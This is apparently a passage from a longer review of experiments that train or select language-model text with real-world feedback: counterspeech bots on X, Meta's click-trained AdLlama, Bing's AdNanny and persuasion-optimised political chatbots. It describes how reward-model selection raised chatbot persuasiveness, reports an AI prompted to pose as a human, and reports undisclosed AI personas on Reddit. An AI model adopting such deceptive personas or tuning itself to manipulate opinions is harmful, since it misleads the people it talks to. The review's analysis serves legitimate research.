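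A second trial by members of the same team supports the result on deletions. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, analyzed 2,102 users contacted between November 2021 and January 2022. Some replies asked the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, some asked the user to remember being attacked online, and some described a friend who had received similar tweets. Together, these three kinds of reply raised deletions from 5.1% to 8.7% (p = 0.003). Replies that simply expressed disapproval raised them to 6.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect on later xenophobic tweets was again not significant. Of the users' 418 answers to the replies, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the attack or attacked the account that had replied.

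In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, the interval for generic empathy runs from 5.3 points fewer deletions to 0.1 points more. This excludes the gains in both earlier trials, so the disagreement is probably not due to chance alone. Bär and colleagues point to changes at X, which they describe as more hostile than before and where users may face fewer repercussions. Both earlier trials ended before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, which is consistent with this explanation. But if users had less to fear, warnings about consequences should have become less effective, and generic warnings were the only replies that helped.

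They also think their experiment was probably large enough to detect modest benefits, because it was larger than earlier ones. This is less convincing, because a much bigger trial suggests that real effects can be small. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) reports on 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with hate speech. Over 20 weeks, videos from Nigerian celebrities reduced hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted for another four months. The videos were preventive, so the trial did not directly test replies. Still, a 5% reduction among the users that Bär and colleagues studied would be less than half a post per person, and their experiment had only about a one in six chance of detecting it.

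### Effects on other readers

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reply makes a hateful tweet less popular with the people who see it. In August and September 2023, their system searched for Polish tweets hostile to Ukrainian refugees, and GPT-4 wrote short replies drawing on 23 articles the team had checked. Human reviewers approved each reply before it went out. The team posted 753 replies and left 729 other hateful tweets unanswered. It then divided each tweet's new likes by its new views, counting both until six days after the experiment's last reply.

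Among original tweets with at least ten views, those that received a reply got 2.66 likes per 100 views, 23% fewer than the 3.46 for those that didn't. Among tweets with at least 100 views, the difference was 8% and not significant. Hateful tweets that were replies also showed no significant difference. The main result is itself borderline, because the p-value of 0.027 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a decrease. A two-sided test would give about 0.054.

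The two groups were also not fully comparable. Reviewers removed tweets from both groups when the classifier had wrongly flagged them as hateful. They removed another 168 from the group due to receive replies because GPT-4's answer was weak, off topic, false or otherwise unsuitable. GPT-4 often went off topic when a tweet contained a picture, video or link, so the control group probably kept more of these tweets. If such tweets attract more likes per view, the replies don't account for all of the 23%.

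Likes per view measure how readers react to a tweet, while deletions and later posts measure how its author behaves. People may keep posting the same things when their tweets get few likes, or delete a tweet they regret after hundreds of people have liked it. Likes per view can also fall without anybody changing their mind, for example if a reply attracts opponents who view the tweet without liking it. This may have happened here, since replies from users other than the bot rose from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views on the same tweets. Podolak and colleagues did not determine whether these users were agreeing or arguing with the author.

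Gennaro and colleagues found that xenophobic tweets received an average of 1.98 likes in the control group and 0.91 after replies that asked for or offered another perspective (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). They counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the extra deletions would explain a drop of only about 4%. Human-written replies may therefore discourage onlookers from endorsing hate even when they have little lasting effect on the person who posted it.

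Getting onlookers to speak up is harder. For *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Civilbot, a chatbot that writes counterspeech in eight styles. They recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually kept silent online. Each participant read eight hateful posts, each with a Civilbot reply, and answered questions before and after. Participants mostly found the bot credible, but its shallow reasoning limited how much it persuaded them. Replies that appealed to facts and reasons generally did better than those that appealed to emotion.

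The effects on willingness to join in were small, some positive and some negative. A good reply encouraged some people, while others felt that the bot had already spoken for them. A bad reply discouraged some people and annoyed others into wanting to answer the post themselves. The participants had agreed to be in a study and were only stating their intentions, so they may act differently in a real thread.

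### Deleted posts and later hate as measures

Researchers can easily verify that a user deleted a post, but they can't easily tell why. The user may have had second thoughts, or may only have wanted to end an argument under the post. Deletions are also rare, so a few dozen users can determine the result of an experiment with thousands.

Researchers count later hate speech with software that can miss much of it. Gennaro and colleagues counted a tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a word from their list and Perspective gave it at least a 50% probability of severe toxicity. By this standard, 0.6% of the control group's later tweets were xenophobic, although everyone in the group had recently posted a xenophobic tweet. A user who switched from slurs to insinuation would appear to have stopped posting hate speech.

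Bär and colleagues counted hate in at most the 100 latest of each user's posts from the two weeks. If a user cut back from 400 posts to 200 and the same share of them was hateful, the total amount of hate would halve but the count would stay the same. Among such heavy users, the count would therefore miss the general drop in posting that Hangartner and colleagues observed.

Some users also disappear before researchers can measure outcomes. Gennaro and colleagues lost 339 of their original 2,441 users, including 253 whom Twitter suspended and 61 who deleted their accounts. If a reply provoked someone into abuse that led to a suspension, the results would not include that person. The losses were similar in most groups, which makes a large bias unlikely. None of the reply trials that tracked authors followed them for longer than four weeks, and none could observe hate that they posted on other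 platforms.

### Prompted models and trained models

Podolak and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions, relevant articles and two sample exchanges. Bär and colleagues gave Llama 3 a description of the strategy and the post to answer. Neither team used the reactions to the replies to improve the model. Their results are evidence about whether fitting a reply to a particular post helps, but they don't show whether training on deletions or likes would produce better replies.

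Live trials do generate data for such training, and randomly assigning users to receive a reply or none helps separate the effect of the reply from the circumstances of the thread. But the trials produce too little data. About 1,070 users received tailored replies from Bär and colleagues, and fewer than 50 of them deleted their posts. Since users who got no reply deleted theirs more often, most of those who deleted would probably have done so anyway. A reward model could learn very little about wording from so few cases, especially as each post received only one reply, so different wordings could not be compared on the same post.

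### Posting to people who have not agreed

Bär and colleagues did not ask users for consent before replying to them. They argue that people consent to public replies when they accept X's terms of service, but that is less than agreeing to take part in an experiment run through accounts that pose as ordinary users. The team had approval from a university ethics board, checked every reply by hand, and informed users afterward, at which point 15 withdrew. If a reply makes a user more hateful, it also harms the people that user attacks, who were not asked for consent either.

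Asking users for consent in advance would probably change the behavior researchers want to observe. Disclosing that an account is automated is easier, and Podolak and colleagues did so in their account's profile. But they told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was a young Polish person and not a language model, so a reader who never opened the profile might have thought a person wrote the replies. Trials of human-written replies have involved deception too. Gennaro and colleagues bought about 900 followers for each of their accounts, and used the accounts to tell some users about a friend from the group those users had attacked.

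Researchers from the University of Zurich drew criticism in 2025 for posting AI-written comments without disclosure on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. The university considered the risks minimal. Critics objected to the lack of consent and to the damage to the forum, whose members could no longer be sure they were arguing with people.

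The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch, and later decided not to publish. The committee told SWI swissinfo.ch that it intended to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. This would address a concern raised in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, that research ethics traditionally emphasizes individual consent even though experiments like this one can also harm a whole community.

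Other studies have handled disclosure and consent differently. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts run by the researchers gave awards to Reddit users. The researchers planned to name the accounts in a public post, because they thought few users would remember the interaction well enough for a private message to make sense. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) consented at the start to the possibility of being shown persuasive information. A counterspeech trial could also ask for consent at the start, but the people who volunteered might be quite different from those who post slurs at strangers.

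## Advertising text trained on click data at Meta

Live trials of counterspeech produce too few deleted posts to train a model on. Advertising produces far more data, because Facebook records whether the user clicks each time it shows an ad. Jiang and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's parent company, used these records to reward a model for writing ad text that people click on, then tested it with nearly 35,000 advertisers. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF) and the model AdLlama.

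AdLlama is the language model in Text Generation, a feature of Meta's tool for setting up ads. An advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookstore at the weekend, and the model suggests rewrites. The advertiser can select, edit or ignore the suggestions, or ask for more, and can run up to five versions in one ad. Meta's delivery system then favors the versions that perform best.

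Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a model trained by SFT to imitate ad rewrites from a larger model, which had been given instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question." A second version was also trained on rewrites by paid human writers. Neither version was trained on clicks. AdLlama started from the second version and was later compared with it in the field test. All three used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which is small and old by current standards.

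### Pairs of ads that differ only in their text

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could write several texts for one ad and let Meta try them out. Jiang and colleagues collected such texts in English, each with 100 to 1,000 characters and at least 2,000 impressions, or views. They paired texts from the same ad and counted the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as the winner, which gave them about 7 million pairs, all written by people.

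An ad's CTR depends on much more than its wording. Ads for restaurants and ads for real estate draw clicks at very different rates, so a model trained on raw CTR could learn to favor the vocabulary of whichever business gets more clicks. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a rental site where listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on the booking rates might call a luxury riverside house affordable. CTR also changes over time. At Upworthy, a US news site, monthly average CTRs rose and fell in nearly the same way across separate sets of headlines, which suggests that the audience or the news had changed.

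These are cases of confounding, where something other than the text affects the outcome and also correlates with certain wording. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) makes the same point in its title. Pairing removes confounding from anything the two texts share, such as the business or the photograph.

Pairing doesn't remove differences in when the texts appeared or who saw them. Loghmani showed this with answers from a question-and-answer site about academic life, where answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited early in the week. Loghmani put "Happy Monday!" at the start of every Monday answer, paired the answers by score and trained a model on the pairs with DPO. About one in seven answers in the data began with the phrase, which did nothing for their quality. A model trained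 by SFT used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers, close to that share, but the DPO model used it in 21.2%.

Meta's data may contain a similar bias. The feature that supplied the pairs "automatically tests and optimizes" which text to show, so two texts with the same targeting criteria may still have reached different people. If the system showed one text mostly to people who click on many ads, that text would have a higher CTR even if its wording were no better. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR to the text, which is justified only if the differences in who saw each text were small or random.

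Upworthy's headline tests avoided this problem because each headline in a test had the same chance of being shown, as *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) explains. In one test, a headline about New York's last chance to preserve its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. Another headline for the same article presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to fracking and got 34 clicks from 2,734 views. Since chance decided who saw which headline, differences between the two audiences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

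### Training the model and choosing when to stop

The reward model learned from the pairs by the Bradley-Terry method. On pairs it had not seen in training, it picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This small advantage can still add up over many ads. Some of the model's apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. At a CTR of 3%, a text with 2,000 views has only about 60 clicks, so in many pairs with similar CTRs, chance determines which text has the higher one.

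Jiang and colleagues then trained the language model with PPO, starting from about 5.5 million human-written ad texts. The quantity to maximize was

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model) − α × length

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. Length is the number of tokens in the ad, and α is the penalty per token. The researchers added this length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, for example, a version with 20 extra tokens would lose 0.2 points, so it would be worth writing only if the reward model gave it at least a 55% chance of beating the shorter version.

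PPO reliably raised the reward model's scores, but after a certain number of steps the ads became worse to read, with irrelevant or repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization. Neither penalty prevented it, so they had to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the ads had declined too far.

They used two checks to choose it. One was a second reward model trained on a different part of the data. If the first reward model's scores keep rising while the second's stall, the language model is probably exploiting a quirk of the first. Hong and colleagues had no second scoring model in their counterspeech experiment. The other check was a small round of human ratings, in which people compared texts directly.

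These checks catch different faults. People easily notice repetition and irrelevance, but they are bad at predicting how many strangers will click. The second reward model predicts clicks, but it was trained on the same kind of ads as the first. If Meta's delivery system biased the CTRs in both parts of the data, both models would have learned the same bias, and only a test with real users could reveal it.

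### The test on Facebook

The field test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 17,217 US advertisers to AdLlama and 17,632 to the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations during the test. For each advertiser, the researchers added up the clicks and views that new ads received in Facebook's mobile feed. They counted only direct-response ads, which are designed to get people to do something, such as buy a product or install an app.

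| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.0296) |
| CTR, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% (p = 0.0046) |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (p < 0.01) |

The adjusted gain of 6.7% amounts to about two more clicks per 1,000 views. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate analysis, clicks per advertiser rose (p = 0.0023) without a significant change in views, so the higher CTR reflects more clicks and not just fewer views.

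The unadjusted gain is about twice as large. Jiang and colleagues calculated it by dividing all the clicks in each group by all the views, which gives advertisers with the most views the most influence. Before the test, an advertiser's ads had received about 16 million views on average, with a standard deviation about nine times as large, so a small number of advertisers accounted for much of the total.

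Random assignment makes two groups of 17,000 advertisers similar on average, but it can easily put more of the large, successful advertisers in one group. Suppose one advertiser supplied 10% of a group's views and had a CTR of 6%, while everyone else had 3%. The group's CTR would be 3.3%, a gain of 10% that had nothing to do with the model. The researchers checked that the two groups had the same average CTR before the test (2.7%), but this check counted every advertiser equally, so it could miss a difference among the largest.

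The adjusted figure comes from a regression that controls for each advertiser's past CTR, budget, industry and other characteristics. The regression predicts that an established advertiser with twice another's past CTR would have a CTR about 50% higher during the test, other things being equal. It also gives more weight to advertisers with more views, so weighting can't explain why its estimate is smaller. AdLlama's group probably happened to include large advertisers whose ads would have done well anyway, which makes 6.7% the better estimate. Other types of regression gave similar results, though they all made the same adjustments.

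### What produced the extra clicks

Random assignment supports the claim that giving advertisers AdLlama raised their CTR. It doesn't show that AdLlama's sentences are 6.7% better at attracting clicks, because advertisers and the delivery system influenced which sentences people saw.

Advertisers who had AdLlama created more text variations but not more ads, so each ad had more variations on average. The delivery system could then choose among more candidates. This is a form of best-of-n selection that uses real clicks instead of a reward model. Extra variations can therefore raise CTR even if the average text is no better.

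As a rough calculation, suppose that the CTRs of different texts for the same ad have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, and that the system always finds the best text. Going from four texts to five, a slightly larger increase than the one in the test, would then raise the ad's CTR by about 1%. With a standard deviation of 30%, it would rise by about 3%. The larger number of texts could therefore explain part of the 6.7%, but probably not all of it unless CTRs vary much more between texts. Jiang and colleagues don't report this variation, so readers can't calculate from their results how much of the 6.7% came from having more texts.

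The researchers interpret the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the advertisers. If so, the reward didn't target this benefit, since the reward model estimated only how Facebook users would respond. The researchers suggest that a future version could weight each text's CTR by the chance that an advertiser will select it. A text that would earn many clicks is useless if every advertiser rejects it. But this reward would also teach the model to write what advertisers like, which may differ from what their customers respond to.

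The 6.7% gain may also understate the effect of AdLlama's text on the ads that used it. It was measured across all of an advertiser's new direct-response ads, including any where the advertiser ignored the suggestions. If, say, only half the views had gone to ads with AI-written text, the gain on those ads would have to be about 13% to produce the same average.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because AdLlama differed from the imitation model in both its training method and its use of click data. Meta could have compared AdLlama with a system that used the same reward model to pick the best of several texts from the imitation model, or with a model trained on the same pairs with DPO. Without those comparisons, the result is stronger evidence for learning from clicks than for any particular way of using them. The test had no group that wrote ads without AI, so it doesn't show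 that AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

Researchers could measure the effect of wording alone by taking texts from both models for the same ads, running equal numbers of each, and showing every text to a random sample of the same audience. The field test measured what happens when advertisers get the new model in the tool they already use, which is of more practical interest to Meta.

### Training on randomized e-mail and headline tests

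In *Causal Alignment*, a 2024 preprint, Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra trained a model on data from A/B tests of marketing e-mails, in which a company randomly divides its recipients and sends each group a different version. Lee calls the trained model a "policy improvement operator," meaning that it takes an existing text and returns one that should perform better. AdLlama does much the same with an advertiser's draft. According to Loghmani, the e-mail model wrote subject lines that got a higher CTR than human-written ones, a comparison that Meta did not make in its test.

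Random assignment gives the e-mail study a cleaner training signal than Meta's pairs, because no delivery system decides who sees which version. But companies have to run a test for every comparison, and some recipients get the worse version, whereas Meta could draw millions of pairs from ads that had already run. For companies that have only historical records, Loghmani proposes estimating the effect of known confounders, such as price, and removing it from the reward before training. The method worked in simulations, but it can't correct for anything the company didn't record.

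Even with randomized data, predicting what people will click on is difficult. Ye and colleagues tested how often models could pick the winner in 17,681 Upworthy headline tests, which averaged 4.37 headlines each. GPT-4 picked the winner in about 38% of tests when prompted, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model in 47%, which the researchers describe as only marginally better than chance. Loghmani trained a model on pairs of Upworthy headlines that reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranks a winner above a loser roughly 82% of the time. This better result doesn't necessarily conflict with the first, because choosing between two headlines is easier than choosing the best of several.

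Ye and colleagues therefore combined prediction with live testing in a method called LOLA, which treats the model's forecast as the result of a small earlier test. A forecast CTR of 1%, for example, might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 views. The site then shows the headlines to readers and gradually moves traffic toward the ones that do well, so real clicks soon outweigh a bad forecast. In simulations with the Upworthy data, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when there was little traffic. With more traffic, it beat both the ordinary test and the model's forecasts alone by 4% to 5%.

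Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on past ads in a single round, without feedback on the ads it wrote. They acknowledge that training on the results of its own ads would let it follow new trends and try formats that no advertiser had used. This training would also correct the reward model where its forecasts for machine-written text are wrong.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, used A/B tests to train a reward model but did not train the language model itself. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes how the company sent e-mails about the same post with two subject lines, one from its existing rule-based system and one from ChatGPT, and labeled the line with the higher click-through rate as the winner. Without the reward model, ChatGPT's lines brought no more visits to the site than the rule-based ones. The company then had the reward model choose among several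 of ChatGPT's lines.

Nextdoor also tried fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model to write the subject lines. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) reports that the reward model preferred the fine-tuned model's lines to the rule-based ones in 84% of cases, compared with 45% for ChatGPT, but most of those lines were identical to the rule-based ones. The average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, so Nextdoor kept ChatGPT and relied on selection. The team also ran a live experiment because it didn't know how much a higher score would increase real engagement.

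### Purchases, accuracy and the reader's interests

Jiang and colleagues describe a 6.7% higher CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they didn't measure sales, which could have changed by more or less than clicks. If the people who made the extra clicks bought nothing, the share of clicks that led to a purchase would fall by about 6%, and an advertiser who pays for each click would spend more for the same revenue. If the text attracted seriously interested customers, that share could rise instead.

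Other researchers have measured purchases directly. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports on three randomized trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran with Wine Access, an online wine retailer. Each trial lasted two weeks and drew on 27,500 subscribers. A registry entry for one trial lists three groups of 9,000. One would get daily newsletters from human writers, another from a language model, and the third from human writers who could use the model. The main outcomes were purchases and profits.

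In one of the three trials, the model had been trained on five years of the company's most successful e-mails. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that the model's messages performed about as well as those by human writers. This is unsurprising, since supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate successful e-mails. The AI e-mails had a higher projected profit because they cost far less to produce. Far fewer people buy wine than click on a link, so the trials may have been too small to detect a difference of the size Meta found.

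Jiang and colleagues didn't report whether AdLlama's ads were accurate either. The model rewrites an advertiser's text without seeing the product, so it could promise a discount or a feature that doesn't exist. The researchers noted that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models had "higher hallucination rates" than the human ones. Training for clicks can also reward exaggeration, because the reward model doesn't check claims and a false offer may attract more clicks than a true one. Advertisers provide some protection because they know their products and review each text before it runs, but they also profit from the clicks. Later experiments with simulated customers directly tested whether training for sales makes models more deceptive.

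Research on headlines provides some evidence of how training on clicks can change style. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard fine-tuning on A/B test results raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2026), another account of the same work, examines how to fine-tune models on A/B tests without these effects. The researchers give the model tested hypotheses about why people click, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist, so that it learns more than a list of successful words.

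A headline with "shocking" in it may well get more clicks, but readers will probably stop believing the word if nearly half of a site's headlines use it. Scoring one text at a time misses this effect, as it does with repeated counterspeech replies. Facebook faces the same problem on a larger scale, since thousands of advertisers would use the same model. Jiang and colleagues say their method doesn't yet consider the diversity of ads across the platform, creativity or the advertiser's preferred tone.

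In an unfinished project, Lee measured a trade-off between engagement and safety in marketing text optimized by AI. Safety takes a lot of resources to evaluate, but he found that consistency with a company's usual voice is an easily measured proxy for it, and that requiring this consistency improved the trade-off. The requirement protects readers only to the extent that the company's usual voice is honest.

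None of these measures covers the interests of the person who sees the ad. The reward is the same whether a click leads someone to a useful product or wastes their time. To measure the difference, Meta would need to know whether people were glad they clicked, for example from surveys, returned purchases or complaints.

### Rewards from other advertising models

Microsoft's Bing Ads uses a reward that is one step further removed from the reader. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that works in the background of the advertising system, judging whether ads match searches, summarizing users' interests, rewriting ads and generating searches for which an ad should appear. Given the keyword "clt airport parking promo code," for example, it proposed "CLT terminal deck parking weekend specials." The model is too slow to choose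 ads while a user waits, so smaller models do that with the help of its output.

After SFT, AdNanny went through a round of RL in which those smaller models supplied the reward. The researchers put a batch of AdNanny's outputs into the existing system, kept the other models fixed, and measured how much the results improved:

reward = g(score with AdNanny's outputs − score without them)

The function g converts the improvement into a reward. For tasks that help the system find ads, the score was mainly recall, the share of relevant ads that appear among the top results. For tasks that help it rank ads, the score was the CTR that another model predicted.

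When the reward is based on a batch's total effect, every output in the batch receives the same reward. If a batch contains ten excellent searches and ninety useless ones, and the total effect is positive, training reinforces all hundred. Useful outputs should still become more likely over many batches because they appear more often in batches with good results, but learning this way is slow. Meta's reward model scores each text separately, which provides more information about which wording to repeat.

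AdNanny's reward has the advantage of measuring what a text adds to the whole system. A search that duplicates fifty existing ones adds nothing to recall, even if it looks sensible on its own. Scoring each text separately, as AdLlama does, can't detect this redundancy.

The evidence for AdNanny is weaker than the evidence for AdLlama because it relies on predicted CTR. Both systems used a model's forecast as a reward, but Meta also counted real clicks in a randomized test. Hu and colleagues report that AdNanny is in use at Bing and give many scores on historical data, but they don't compare live clicks or purchases. They acknowledge that a mismatch between these scores and the company's actual goals could limit the gains, and that the reward doesn't directly reflect long-term value to users.

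Their tests also found a side effect outside advertising. After fine-tuning on advertising tasks alone, the model's score on ToxiGen, a benchmark of subtle machine-written hate speech, fell from 0.862 to 0.396, while its average over 18 general benchmarks fell only from 0.867 to 0.819. Adding a small amount of general training data restored both. The researchers could fix the problem because they had tested for it, since the advertising scores they were trying to improve would not have revealed it.

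## Political chatbots trained on measured changes of opinion

No website records changes of opinion the way Facebook records clicks on ads, so researchers who want to train a chatbot to change opinions have to survey people before and after they talk to it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used conversations from the first experiment as training data to make models more persuasive, then tested those models in new conversations.

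The total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. The version accepted by the journal *Science* gives this second figure, but the preprint does not. The main results are the same in both versions, and the few revised estimates changed only slightly.

### Measuring a change of opinion

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each rated their agreement with three statements about one issue, such as a housing or immigration policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model and rated the same statements again. The average political conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or working from home.

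The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who had a political conversation minus the average final rating in the control group, adjusted for the first ratings. If both groups start at 55, and the political group ends at 66 and the control group at 57, the effect is 9 points rather than 11, because ratings rose by 2 points without persuasion.

Individual answers vary much more than these averages. The published standard errors suggest that final ratings scattered around their predicted values with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 3,500 conversations with each of two chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. Most of the differences between methods in this study are between zero and three points, so it needed a large sample.

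Hackenburg and colleagues also checked how long the effect lasted. Right after a conversation with GPT-4o, opinions on one set of issues had moved by 8.8 points, and a month later 36% of that shift remained. On a broader set, opinions had initially moved by 9.0 points, and 42% of that shift remained after a month. This persistence makes it less likely that participants merely gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had little reason to keep doing so a month later.

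In the same data, conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message on the day, but almost all of that advantage had disappeared a month later. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o instead of chatting with it, and their opinions moved by 6.1 points. After a month, the effect was 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation. Both of the later estimates are uncertain by a point or more in either direction, so conversation may still have a modest lasting advantage.

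### The methods compared

The experiments randomly varied the model, the prompt, the training method and the information the model had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Models | Added effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | all | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | two Llama models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
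| Reward model choosing each reply | two Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model choosing each reply | commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Information about the participant | all | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | all, without persuasion training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

Every prompt included an instruction to persuade, so comparing prompts shows the effect of suggesting a method. The basic prompt, which included no method, moved opinions by 8.34 points. The information prompt, which included an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, moved them by 10.60 points, 27% more.

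The other prompts drew on research into how people persuade each other. Telling stories and pointing out that others agree did no better than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, did 0.8 points worse than the basic prompt, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, did 1.5 points worse. These results apply to text conversations of a few minutes with a model. The researchers acknowledge that a canvasser on a doorstep might use the same methods much better.

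The information prompt also wasn't the best in every part of the study. In the first set of conversations, which included many small models, a prompt based on parliamentary debate techniques added 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the information prompt. A model has to be able to produce relevant facts before it can use them in an argument.

### Imitating successes and choosing among replies

To select examples for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers predicted each participant's final rating from the first rating, the issue, and personal details such as age and party. After excluding the weakest models, they kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction. This avoided selecting conversations merely because the participant already agreed. They then trained two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, on about 9,000 of the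 selected conversations. The gain of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance.

Noise in the ratings probably explains much of this disappointing result. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 2 points, while the ratings scatter by 15 points. The top-rated quarter would then be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than the average conversation, because most of them were rated highly due to an easily persuaded participant or a chance answer. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain only those 0.3 points.

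To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, including those that failed to persuade. They cut the conversations off at various points and trained the model to predict how persuasive each would eventually be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped keep it from memorizing its examples. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies in each round, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

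This is best-of-n selection rather than RL, because the scores never changed the weights of the chatbot that wrote the replies. Selection also keeps a chatbot fairly close to its usual behavior, because choosing the best of 12 drafts produces a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 per reply. RL has no such built-in limit. Other researchers have used RL to train persuasive models, but with rewards from simulated listeners.

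Selection added 2.32 points for the two Llama models. This is much better evidence than Hong and colleagues' forecasts for best-of-10 selection, because it comes from people's own ratings. Errors in the reward model could reduce the measured gain but not inflate it.

The comparison with SFT isn't quite like for like, since the fine-tuned model wrote one reply per round and the selection system wrote at least 12. When the two methods were combined, the small Llama model moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 9.0 for selection alone, so SFT added little.

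Selection alone raised the small model's effect by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose all of the small model's replies. Anyone copying the system exactly would still depend on OpenAI and would have to generate and score about 80 drafts for a typical conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether a small reward model could choose as well.

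Selection helped the commercial models from OpenAI and xAI much less. It had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined gain of 0.63. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. The candidate replies also all came from a single prompt, and a system that could pick a statistic in one round and a story in the next might gain more.

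### Personal information and model size

The researchers tested whether personal data makes chatbots more persuasive, as many people fear. It increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point in every version. The models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and in some versions also details such as age, education, ideology and party. The researchers tried including this information in the prompt, in the SFT data and in the reward model's input.

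One possible reason is that participants reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. A model without a profile can still respond to somebody who mentions renting a flat or working in a hospital. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of having a profile in advance than about the value of adapting to the listener. A profile might matter more for a single message, where the model gets no reply to learn from.

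Larger models were generally more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers fine-tuned for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power for initial training was associated with 1.83 points more opinion change. Among commercial models, the estimate was too uncertain to establish a gain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, although both were thought to be larger.

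It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the two versions, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the difference or whether persuasion was a goal. The difference was larger than the effect of any method that Hackenburg and colleagues designed specifically for persuasion.

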